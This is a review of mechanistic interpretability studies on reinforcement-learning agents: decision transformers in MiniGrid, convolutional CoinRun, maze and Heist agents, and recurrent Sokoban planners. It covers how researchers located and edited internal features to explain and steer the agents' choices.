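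Bloom's next agent, MemoryDT, needs its history to succeed. It plays MiniGrid's Memory task, in which the agent starts beside a key or a ball and then walks down a corridor. At the end, a key is on one side and a ball is on the other, and the agent has to go to the one that matches the first object. Bloom calls the first object the instruction and the other two the targets. On the direct route, the agent sees the instruction only at the start.

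The correct turn is the exclusive-or of two facts: which object is the instruction and which way round the targets are. Changing either fact alone reverses the correct turn. This makes the task convenient for patching, because successfully changing the network's representation of either fact should reverse the turn it makes.

MemoryDT has three layers with eight heads each, vectors of 256 numbers, and a context of 26 tokens, which covers nine time steps. It keeps LayerNorm and uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, in its MLPs. Its behaviour is still simple, as it walks forward four times, turns left or right, and goes to the object on that side.

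In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom describes one exception. When the request is about 0.9, the instruction is a key, and the key is on the left at the end of the corridor, the agent turns right twice, which leaves it facing the instruction again, then turns right once more and walks to the key. With a request of 0 in the same position, the agent turns towards the ball 88% of the time. Bloom takes this as a sign that the network has the information it needs, even though it makes extra turns when the request is high.

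Bloom used this position to trace the instruction through the network. The logit difference between left and right was −0.066, so the agent gave the two turns almost equal probability. Changing the key in the first observation to a ball moved the difference to −8.275, which makes a right turn about 3,900 times as probable as a left turn. Patching showed that the instruction goes directly from the token of the first observation to the token of the latest one, where the network predicts the turn. Bloom did not find how the network combines the instruction with the arrangement of the targets.

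Patching the requested return gave a more puzzling result. The reward comes only at the end of an episode, so all the return tokens in the context have the same value, and Bloom had to change them together to keep the input realistic. The logit differences in the two runs were −0.066 and −5.096. Restoring the output of the second layer's MLP recovered 0.87 of the gap, but restoring that of the third layer's MLP recovered none of it. Bloom found this weird and wondered whether it was a mistake.

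The two scores could be consistent if each patch replaced only one component's output, because the second MLP's output could then travel along the residual stream to the logits without the third MLP adding anything. Even so, we would not know what the second MLP computes from the request. Bloom may also have swapped the labels of the runs. The post assigns −0.066 to a request of 0 and −5.096 to a request of 0.9, but it describes the agent as undecided at 0.9 and turning right at 0.

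Bloom suspected that the repeated return tokens made MemoryDT harder to analyse. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) removes this redundancy to improve performance. On two simulated locomotion tasks, standard decision transformers spread their attention widely over the context, while the modified ones concentrated it on neighbouring time steps. The shorter input and more focused attention could also make the modified models easier to analyse.

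### Predicting which objects will fool the agent

Bloom ended the first post on MemoryDT with the words "I don't understand this model, yet". The follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023), examined the narrower question of how the network represents the instruction.

Each observation token in MemoryDT is the sum of learned vectors, one for each item in view, such as "key at (2,6)". The agent may see the instruction at several positions in its field of view, for example if it turns early or looks back. Bloom and Bailey compared the directions of the item vectors and found that those for instruction objects at different positions formed clusters. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Two directions accounted for 85% of the variance. The first, at about 60%, separated keys from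 balls at all the positions they had grouped.

Bloom and Bailey named this direction the instruction feature. No item in the input stands for "the instruction is a key", so the network must have learned during training to give these vectors a shared direction. PCA on the target objects produced two other interpretable directions, one for targets seen from the start of the corridor and one for targets seen from the end. The second direction for the instruction was harder to interpret. PCA forces its directions to be at right angles, even though the network's features may not be.

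To test the instruction feature, Bloom and Bailey then predicted that when the instruction is a key, adding two balls at other positions where an instruction can appear would make the agent act as if the instruction were a ball. The training data contained no such frames. They added the decoy balls to the first observation, let the agent walk forward four steps and measured its preference between left and right. The two decoys usually had between 0.8 and 0.9 of the effect of swapping the instruction itself, and at most 0.92. The effect may have been smaller because the decoys shifted the observation less far along the instruction feature than a real swap does.

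The effect of a single decoy was less predictable. In about half the cases, one decoy had roughly half the effect of both, as simple addition would suggest, but in others it did almost nothing. In one situation, a key at one position had 0.43 of the effect of both decoys, while a key at the other position had only 0.03.

Adding an object changes many coordinates of the observation vector, so the decoys might have worked through something other than the instruction feature. Bloom and Bailey checked this by changing the vector only along the feature's direction. The logit difference changed much as it had with the decoys, which is good evidence that this direction is responsible. The decoys also worked on a second model with a different type of MLP, sometimes having a larger effect than a real swap. The feature is therefore not specific to one training run, although both models learned from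 the same data.

Reversing the feature reversed the turn except when the request was high and the targets were in the order key, ball, apparently the arrangement in which the agent sometimes looks back. MemoryDT therefore does not compute a clean exclusive-or. The logit difference also followed an S-shaped curve in some situations and a nearly straight line in others, and Bloom and Bailey suggest that different mechanisms may be involved.

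The decoys provide stronger evidence than most of the one-layer analysis because Bloom and Bailey predicted their effect in advance and tested it on inputs unlike any in training. But they support only a limited explanation. The instruction feature is a property of the input embeddings, before any attention head or MLP, and finding it did not require splitting the logits into contributions from components. Bloom and Bailey treated everything between the embeddings and the action as a black box. They planned to find the circuits that use the feature and to explain the failed reversals.

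They do not seem to have published that work. Bailey's list of projects, *Research*, includes the October 2023 post but no follow-up. ML Anthology's page *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* lists papers from 2025 and 2026 on sparse autoencoders, eliciting particular activations and behaviours, and open problems in interpretability.

### Learning a new maze from the context

MemoryDT has to remember one fact in an environment it was trained on. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) studies in-context reinforcement learning, in which a transformer uses a record of exploration in its context to work out how to act in an unfamiliar environment, without any change to its weights. The training method comes from *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023). Each token in the context holds one transition (a state, an action, the next state and the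 reward). A final query token holds the agent's current state, and the network learns to predict the best action in that state. Unlike a decision transformer, it receives no requested return and learns from correct actions rather than recorded ones.

Fang and Rajan's network has three layers and vectors of 512 numbers. One version navigates a 5-by-5 grid with a reward at an unknown location. The network receives each state as a vector of ten random numbers, and test environments use new vectors, so it cannot recognise places from training. It performs almost as well as possible after encountering the reward once in its context. In more than 60% of tests it took a shorter route than the one in the record, compared with 2% for a random policy.

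Fang and Rajan first looked for two standard strategies. One is value learning, in which the agent would represent the expected return from its current state. Linear probes could read such a value in the grid, but they did better when the value was based on straight-line distance than when it was based on the moves the agent can make, which suggests that they were picking up geometry. In a second version of the task, a branching maze, the probes could read the value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the agent through the whole maze.

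An agent that plans a path would need information about the states between itself and the goal. Integrated gradients gave high scores to transitions near the agent and near the goal, and low scores to those in between. Fang and Rajan also stopped the query token from attending to the intermediate transitions, and the network still chose correctly. These tests rule out planning at decision time, but the network could still work out parts of a path earlier, while it processes the recorded transitions.

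For the grid, Fang and Rajan propose that the network arranges the states on an internal map, calculates the direction from the agent to the goal, and moves that way. If the agent is at (x, y) and the goal at (x*, y*), the direction is the angle of the vector (x* − x, y* − y). In an open grid, this angle is enough to choose a good move without retrieving a path.

By the second layer, linear probes could recover the agent's position to within about one square and the angle to the goal with high accuracy. Blocking attention to individual transitions did little harm in the first and third layers. In the second, it hurt performance when the blocked transitions were close to the agent or the goal, so that layer probably compares the two positions. Transitions mostly attend to nearby ones in the first layer and more widely in the second, which fits the network joining neighbouring places before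 building a map of the whole grid.

The branching maze, a binary tree with 127 states, requires a different strategy. The agent can stay where it is, move up to the parent or move down to either child. The best action is to go up, except in the six states on the route from the root to the reward that require a downward move. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network marks the transitions on this route while processing its context. At decision time, it checks whether any marked transition involves the current state. If so, it takes the correct branch, and if not, it goes up.

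Fang and Rajan tested this by restricting what the query token could attend to in the last layer. Attending only to transitions involving the current state was enough to preserve the decision. Among these, transitions on the route worked whether they led towards the reward or away from it, while transitions off the route made the output worse. A transition away from the reward can help because the network also represents the action that would undo it. Probes for whether a transition was on the route became accurate first near the reward and at the far end, then for the transitions in between.

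The explanation covers the main decisions in both tasks at the level of layers and tokens, but it does not identify the heads and weights that calculate the angle or mark the route. For the grid, a probe can read the angle, which shows that the information is available. Changing the angle inside the network and seeing whether the agent turns would test more directly whether the agent uses it. Fang and Rajan trained five models and analysed the best one, though they report that adding layers or using uncorrelated state vectors made no meaningful difference.

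The transformer made some of these tests easier because it keeps past experiences in separate tokens, so an analyst can block access to one experience at one layer and leave the others in place. This is harder in a recurrent network, which mixes its past into a single state. The transformer's advantage here does not come from its residual stream.

### Sparse features in newer agents

By 2026, the tools for finishing an analysis like that of MemoryDT had become easier to obtain. *DT-Circuits* (Sadhumitha S., 2026) is a software toolkit that wraps a decision transformer in TransformerLens. It includes direct logit attribution, activation patching and a method that automatically removes connections to find the smallest circuit sufficient for a task. It also trains sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and lets users switch off components while watching the agent play in MiniGrid. The toolkit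 makes decision transformers easier to study, but its documentation reports no experimental findings, so it has not yet added to what is known about them.

Other recent studies use sparse autoencoders to look for readable features. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to an agent that chooses actions token by token in the Game of Hidden Rules, where the player has to discover which objects belong in which buckets. Besides reconstructing the agent's internal vector at each decision, this autoencoder predicts the action logits from the same active features. The study compares the features with concepts such as the chosen shape or bucket, using

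precision = P(concept present | feature active).

A feature that is active for a single decision can score a perfect 1, so the study also measures how many of a concept's decisions the precise features cover. Both measures are correlational, so a feature can match the chosen bucket exactly without having caused the choice.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, combines this kind of scoring with interventions. Zhang studied a six-layer network that predicts legal moves in Othello on a 6-by-6 board from the list of moves so far. Zhang trained sparse autoencoders on its residual stream and replaced its MLPs with transcoders, which reproduce an MLP's output from a small number of active features. The features preserve nearly all of the network's ability to predict legal moves. When Zhang substituted the autoencoder and transcoder outputs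 for the originals, at least 99.3% of the network's top predictions were legal, compared with 99.62% before.

For each feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree that uses yes-or-no facts about the game to predict when the feature is active. A feature counted as cleanly explained if the tree's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was above 0.99. The share of transcoder features that passed fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. For the autoencoders on the residual stream, it fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Six interventions in early and middle layers confirmed that changing features alters the predicted moves.

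Part of the decline may come from the limited list of hand-written facts used to describe features, since Zhang found that 13–20% of features had no suitable description in it. A longer list might explain more of them. But tracing a complete circuit requires every feature along it to have a clear meaning, and Zhang considers this an open challenge even for a network trained on random games, which had no strategy to learn beyond the rules.

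## How much of a convolutional actor-critic network has been explained?

Researchers studying convolutional agents have mostly learned which objects a network detects and where it represents them. They have used this knowledge to make agents ignore hazards or walk to a chosen spot. They know much less about how a network uses the objects on the screen to choose a sensible move.

### What a CoinRun agent detects

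*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analysed an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Each level has a coin at the end and enemies, buzzsaws and lava along the way. The agent has no memory and sees one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time, so the game shows the character's speed in a corner of the image. PPO training took about two billion time steps.

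To make the network easier to analyze, Hilton and colleagues started from the IMPALA network, kept only five convolutional layers, and removed the residual connections so that all information would pass through every layer. They thought the small number of layers helped most, because it concentrated object detection in the third layer. Turner, by contrast, later complained that the maze network had no unbroken residual sum.

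CoinRun rewards the agent only for getting the coin, so the critic's output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level. Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, to divide this output among the activations of the third layer. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns, and labelled each pattern by looking at the image patches where it was strongest. Some patterns detected coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Most were close to single channels, as one would expect if the ReLU makes the channels a privileged basis.

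These detectors explain some individual errors. In one level, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin detector. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching character resembled a buzzsaw.

To test the detectors, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights. If v is the direction of a pattern in the third layer, the matrix

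P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Building P into the next layer's weights should make the agent blind to one type of object. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed.

| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
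| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw detector | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the detector for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits changed the agent's behaviour, so the actor must depend on these detectors too, which attribution to the critic could not show.

In the last row, removing the buzzsaw detector had (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37), or about 39%, of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws altogether. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

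The attribution scores are also hard to interpret. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network that should raise its value estimate by 2% there could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. A positive score for coins also doesn't show that the agent seeks coins. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end will run past a coin placed elsewhere and head for the end.

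### Readable features and varied levels

Hilton and colleagues found the other four layers much harder to interpret. The early layers seemed to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colours, and the late ones mixed several objects together. CoinRun randomises where objects appear, but it has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. When the data vary little, a network can do well by memorising, without learning features that generalise.

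Hilton and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated how interpretable each network's features were, without being told how many levels it was trained on. The table gives averages over the networks and raters.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
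| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

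If the hypothesis is right, varied training data could make an agent of either kind easier to explain. The goal in Bloom's grid world was fixed, for example, and this lack of variety made it hard to tell which cues the network used.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The maze network that Turner described to Bloom is a harder case because nobody had simplified it for analysis. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Langosco and colleagues had trained it with PPO on 100,000 mazes, all with the cheese in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

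Mini and colleagues first studied this choice through the agent's behavior, without examining the network's internals. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a point they call the decision square. A logistic regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was less likely to choose the cheese when the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was large, even after accounting for the number of steps, which is all that would matter to an ideal agent.

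In their earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) began by recording the activations about halfway through the network, with and without cheese in the maze, while the agent stood at its starting square. The difference between the two is the "cheese vector". Subtracting it at every step made the agent ignore the cheese most of the time, while adding it had very little effect.

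The team had also built a maze editor and a display of the network's activations that updated whenever someone changed the maze. Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. The team found eleven channels like this among the layer's 128 by moving the cheese and watching the display. They could do this by eye because each channel is a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze.

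To test what the eleven channels do, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with values from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this swap should not change the agent's behaviour when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the agent should act as if its own cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed 40% of the time when the locations differed and 11% when they matched. The channels therefore mainly carry the location, but something else in them also affects the agent.

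A comparison with eleven other channels, chosen at random, gave a weaker result. This time Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed. But most of their effect remained even when the location stayed the same, which the team had not expected. These effects are also averages, which can hide large changes at a few important squares.

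### Steering the agent with one number

The layer has 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for targets near the path the agent usually took to the top right.

They measured success with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target,

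P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps and π(a|s) is the probability of taking the required action a in state s. They removed the cheese and tried every open square as a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all eleven channels.

These figures are probabilities per step, so the chance of following the whole path is much lower. At 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 per step, 2.6% of the time.

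Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they had not found. That is plausible, since real cheese affects every channel that responds to it and the edits affect at most eleven. However, one large value only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces, so later layers may respond to it less strongly. Replacing activations with values from another maze gives a more natural pattern, but we can't interpret the 40% result without knowing how often moving the real cheese changes the agent's choice in the same mazes.

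### From the cheese's location to a move

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined other layers of the same network. The first layer responds to walls, paths and corners, but none of its channels responds specifically to the agent or the cheese. In the next block, some channels are active near the agent, but they found none that do the same for the cheese. They could not interpret the deeper layers by eye.

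Trim and Grayston also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. In one maze, the area around the cheese strongly affected the output, yet the agent moved away from it towards the top-right corner. They wondered whether the agent treats the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. But when they placed the agent in the corner, it moved towards the cheese with a probability below 10%, which counts against this idea.

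In the last convolutional layer, some channels represent directions. When the activations in channel 121 add up to more than 30, the agent nearly always goes up, and the same is true of channel 73 and going right. If the cheese is in the region where it was placed during training, a high value in channel 121 almost always means that the way to the cheese is up. If the cheese is elsewhere and channel 121 is high, the agent still goes up in about 95% of cases, often towards the corner instead of the cheese. In a test on 1,000 mazes, setting channel 121 to zero raised the agent's success at reaching cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%. Part of the agent's preference for the corner therefore comes from a direction signal that is reliable only when the cheese is in its training region.

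Seven convolutional layers lie between the cheese-tracking channels and these direction channels. Somewhere in those layers, the network has to combine the cheese's location with the layout of the walls, and none of these studies explains how. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the later layers use any of the cheese-tracking channels. For example, channels 55 and 42 both follow the cheese, but editing channel 42 affects the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

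The architecture makes this step hard to trace. Its pooling and ReLU steps rule out an exact split of the logits. Each convolution also passes data only between neighbouring squares of its grid, so information about distant walls has to spread gradually or be combined in the fully connected layers at the end.

### Several goals in the same channels

In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order to open locks, and then reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a PPO agent with five convolutional layers, based on Hilton and colleagues' design.

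The thesis author tested whether each key had its own channels, as the maze results might suggest, by recording the agent walking the same route through a T-shaped maze with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to all four objects. Their average activations rose and fell almost identically along the route, with mean correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the last two convolutional layers, but the overall level differed for each object.

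This suggested an unusually simple edit, adding one constant to every activation in a layer. In a maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, the agent normally went to the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze. But the author could not predict which constant would select which object, and is unsure why subtracting works.

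The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. As the agent collects objects, the activations around them rise towards zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant would therefore make the layer's activations resemble those from later in the game, when the agent needs a different key.

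The author tested this by setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Changing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm, whichever object was there. Zero is within the normal range of activations, so this test is better evidence than the large offsets. However, it also erases any positive activations in those arms, so it doesn't show that the negative ones are responsible.

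Linear probes gave less convincing evidence that the network first selects a target and then computes a direction. Probe accuracy for the current target fell from 99.3% in the fourth convolutional layer to 76.8% in the second fully connected layer, while accuracy for the direction rose only from 63.6% to 67.3%. In the output layer, the direction probe did no better than chance, even though that layer contains the action scores, so the probe results may not be a good guide to how the network selects actions.

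### Sparse autoencoders on convolutional agents

The shared channels in the Heist agent might be mixtures of features that a sparse autoencoder could separate. The thesis author trained five autoencoders on each of the last two convolutional layers, with four times as many features as channels. The autoencoders preserved essentially all of the agent's performance, but a single feature, like the original channels, could redirect the agent to different objects depending on its strength. By contrast, some features in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) encode a connection between two particular squares.

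The Heist result supports the idea that the network represents its targets by level. The interventions are weaker evidence for this than the autoencoders' accuracy might suggest, because most successful redirections needed activations above the 99.9th percentile of normal play.

DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, studied deep Q networks, a related type of agent. A deep Q network predicts the return of each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction, so it has no separate actor. DuPlessie found some readable features but also many "dead" ones that never became active. The most effective networks tended to produce similar numbers of dead features, which may mean that the number of remaining features is close to what the task requires.

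An earlier paper, DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, describes an autoencoder feature from the Atari game Ms. Pacman that was active when the character moved left along the bottom of the screen. The feature raised the scores for going up or continuing left. About 80% of the autoencoder's 2,048 features appeared dead in a test of 1,000 games.

DuPlessie could calculate each feature's effect on the action scores exactly, because the autoencoder was applied to the last hidden layer and only linear steps follow that layer. The calculation does not show how the earlier layers computed the feature.

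### Easy to steer, hard to explain

The maze network was surprisingly easy to influence. The cheese vector was the first edit the team tried, on the first network they examined, and it required no training. They made this early causal finding even though the network lacks an unbroken residual sum. They did have to write their own software for viewing and changing activations, whereas Bloom could build on TransformerLens.

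The edits are also fairly robust. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 by hand on a single maze, and it worked in many others, though not for every target.

Both of the main cases are only partly explained, but the researchers had a good way to measure what they had missed. They could compare an internal edit with a change to the game itself, such as hiding the buzzsaws or moving the cheese. Bloom and Bailey similarly compared their decoys with a real change of instruction. These checks depend on an editable environment, so they suit either architecture.

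These explanations fall short of Bloom's account of a decision transformer mainly in depth. Bloom used the weights of a single attention head to explain much of how the agent avoids obstacles, while the studies of convolutional agents mostly describe what channels represent and how changing them affects the agent. But Bloom's agent had only one layer and received its observations as symbols. In the three-layer MemoryDT, Bloom and Bailey also found a feature that controls the agent's choice, but they didn't explain how the network gets from that feature to an action. The difference in how deeply these networks have been explained may therefore owe more to their size than to their architecture.

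## How much of a recurrent actor-critic network has been explained?

The best-explained actor-critic network plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It is recurrent, with no attention heads and no residual stream from its input to its action scores. Researchers have nevertheless worked out from its weights how it builds a route for a box and revises that route when it runs into a wall. This goes well beyond what Bloom and Bailey found about MemoryDT, and is the strongest evidence against the claim that sequence-model agents are easier to reverse-engineer.

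### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled room. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. For *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated a large set of levels, each with four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playable area. Later studies use the same set. The agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and receives a small penalty for every step.

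Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. They named their network DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that keeps its memory in channels, with one value for each square of the board, and updates them by convolution. DRC(3,3) has three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each. Before each move, it runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick".

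At every tick, each layer combines the encoded observation with its own previous output and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer instead receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. Each layer also receives averages and maxima over the whole board, which let information cross the board quickly. After the third tick, the top layer's output passes through a hidden layer of 256 units to the policy and value heads.

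After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 96% for a large ResNet and 92% for a plain convolutional network. It solved more levels when the researchers gave it a few "thinking steps" at the start of each level, during which they showed it the same observation again and ignored the move it chose. Guez and colleagues saw this as a sign of planning, but their evidence came only from the agent's behaviour.

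### Reading a plan from single squares

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for plans inside it. They guessed that the network would store a plan square by square. They used the rest of the episode to label each square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was up, down, left, right or never.

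They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the 32 values that a layer's memory holds for one square. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the observation. The table gives the middle layer's F1 scores, averaged over the five answers.

| What the probe receives | Agent's next step onto the square | Next box push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at that square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
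| Memory at that square and its neighbours | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Observation of that square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation of that square and its neighbours | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The network's memory contains far more information about the future than the observation does. Probes on the memory barely improve when they are also given the neighbouring squares, so the network stores each part of the plan mainly at the square it concerns.

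Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a plan as an ordered list of moves. They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, yet they did only slightly better than probes trained on the observation. The plan therefore resembles a set of directions attached to individual squares more than an ordered list of moves.

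The probes' predictions also became more accurate from tick to tick when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Pictures of the arrows showed routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one set of hand-made levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but had to wait three steps to reach that rate when it was fourteen squares long. One would expect this if a route has to grow back along the corridor before it can influence the first move.

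*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a DRC(3,3) agent often walks in a circle early in a level, despite the penalty for each step. Giving it six thinking steps at the start, during which the network computes but the agent doesn't move, removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for 30 or more steps in at least 60% of the levels. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the agent time to think.

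### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. If g is the memory at a square and w is the probe's vector for a particular answer, their edit is

g′ = g + w.

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

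| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit with random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between vectors. Some of the effect may therefore come from just disturbing the memory along the short route. The box edit in the third layer is the most convincing result, since random vectors almost never had the same effect there. The levels were also simple, and each set of 200 consisted of 25 designs in eight rotated or mirrored versions.

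Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used harder standard levels and a more careful edit. If h is the activation and p the probe's vector, they computed

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

The edit moves the activation just far enough for the probe's score to reach a chosen value α, and leaves it alone if the score is already high enough. On average, editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, but editing the agent's own planned direction did so in only 7.1%. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, which the network tends to resist. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked without making the level unsolvable, the figures rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

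These experiments established that the network has a plan and uses it, but not how it makes the plan. Bush and colleagues thought the growing and changing arrows looked like a search that evaluates alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious in 2024, because they could not find a representation of how good each plan was. The probes could not show whether the network was doing such a search, because they decoded only the plan and not the process that produced it.

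### Ninety-six channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the 2024 network again, this time without probes. They inspected all 96 output channels across its three layers by hand and found that many represent a direction. For example, if the "box right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square.

| Group | Channels | What the activity follows |
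|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | The next move |
| Next action across the board | 4 | The next move, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern the researchers could identify |

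The first three groups make up the 59 "path channels". The short-term channels follow moves up to about ten steps ahead, and the long-term channels follow moves ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. It holds the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one once the first box has passed.

Many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and some represent a planned move with negative values, so reading them took some care. The labels are also approximate. A linear model given the current objects and the future moves could predict the activity of the box-movement channels with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.21 from the current objects alone. For the channels without a label, the correlation was 0.40, not far below the 0.48 for combined path channels, so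 some of them may also carry part of the plan.

Two tests support the labels. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step, but let the channels recompute their activity from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. Long-term information is clearly concentrated in the path channels, but the other channels hold some too.

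In the second test, they edited channels according to their labels to make the agent choose a different action. They compared the results with the best-case scores of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Agent took an intended alternative action |
|---|---|
| Next action across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
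| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

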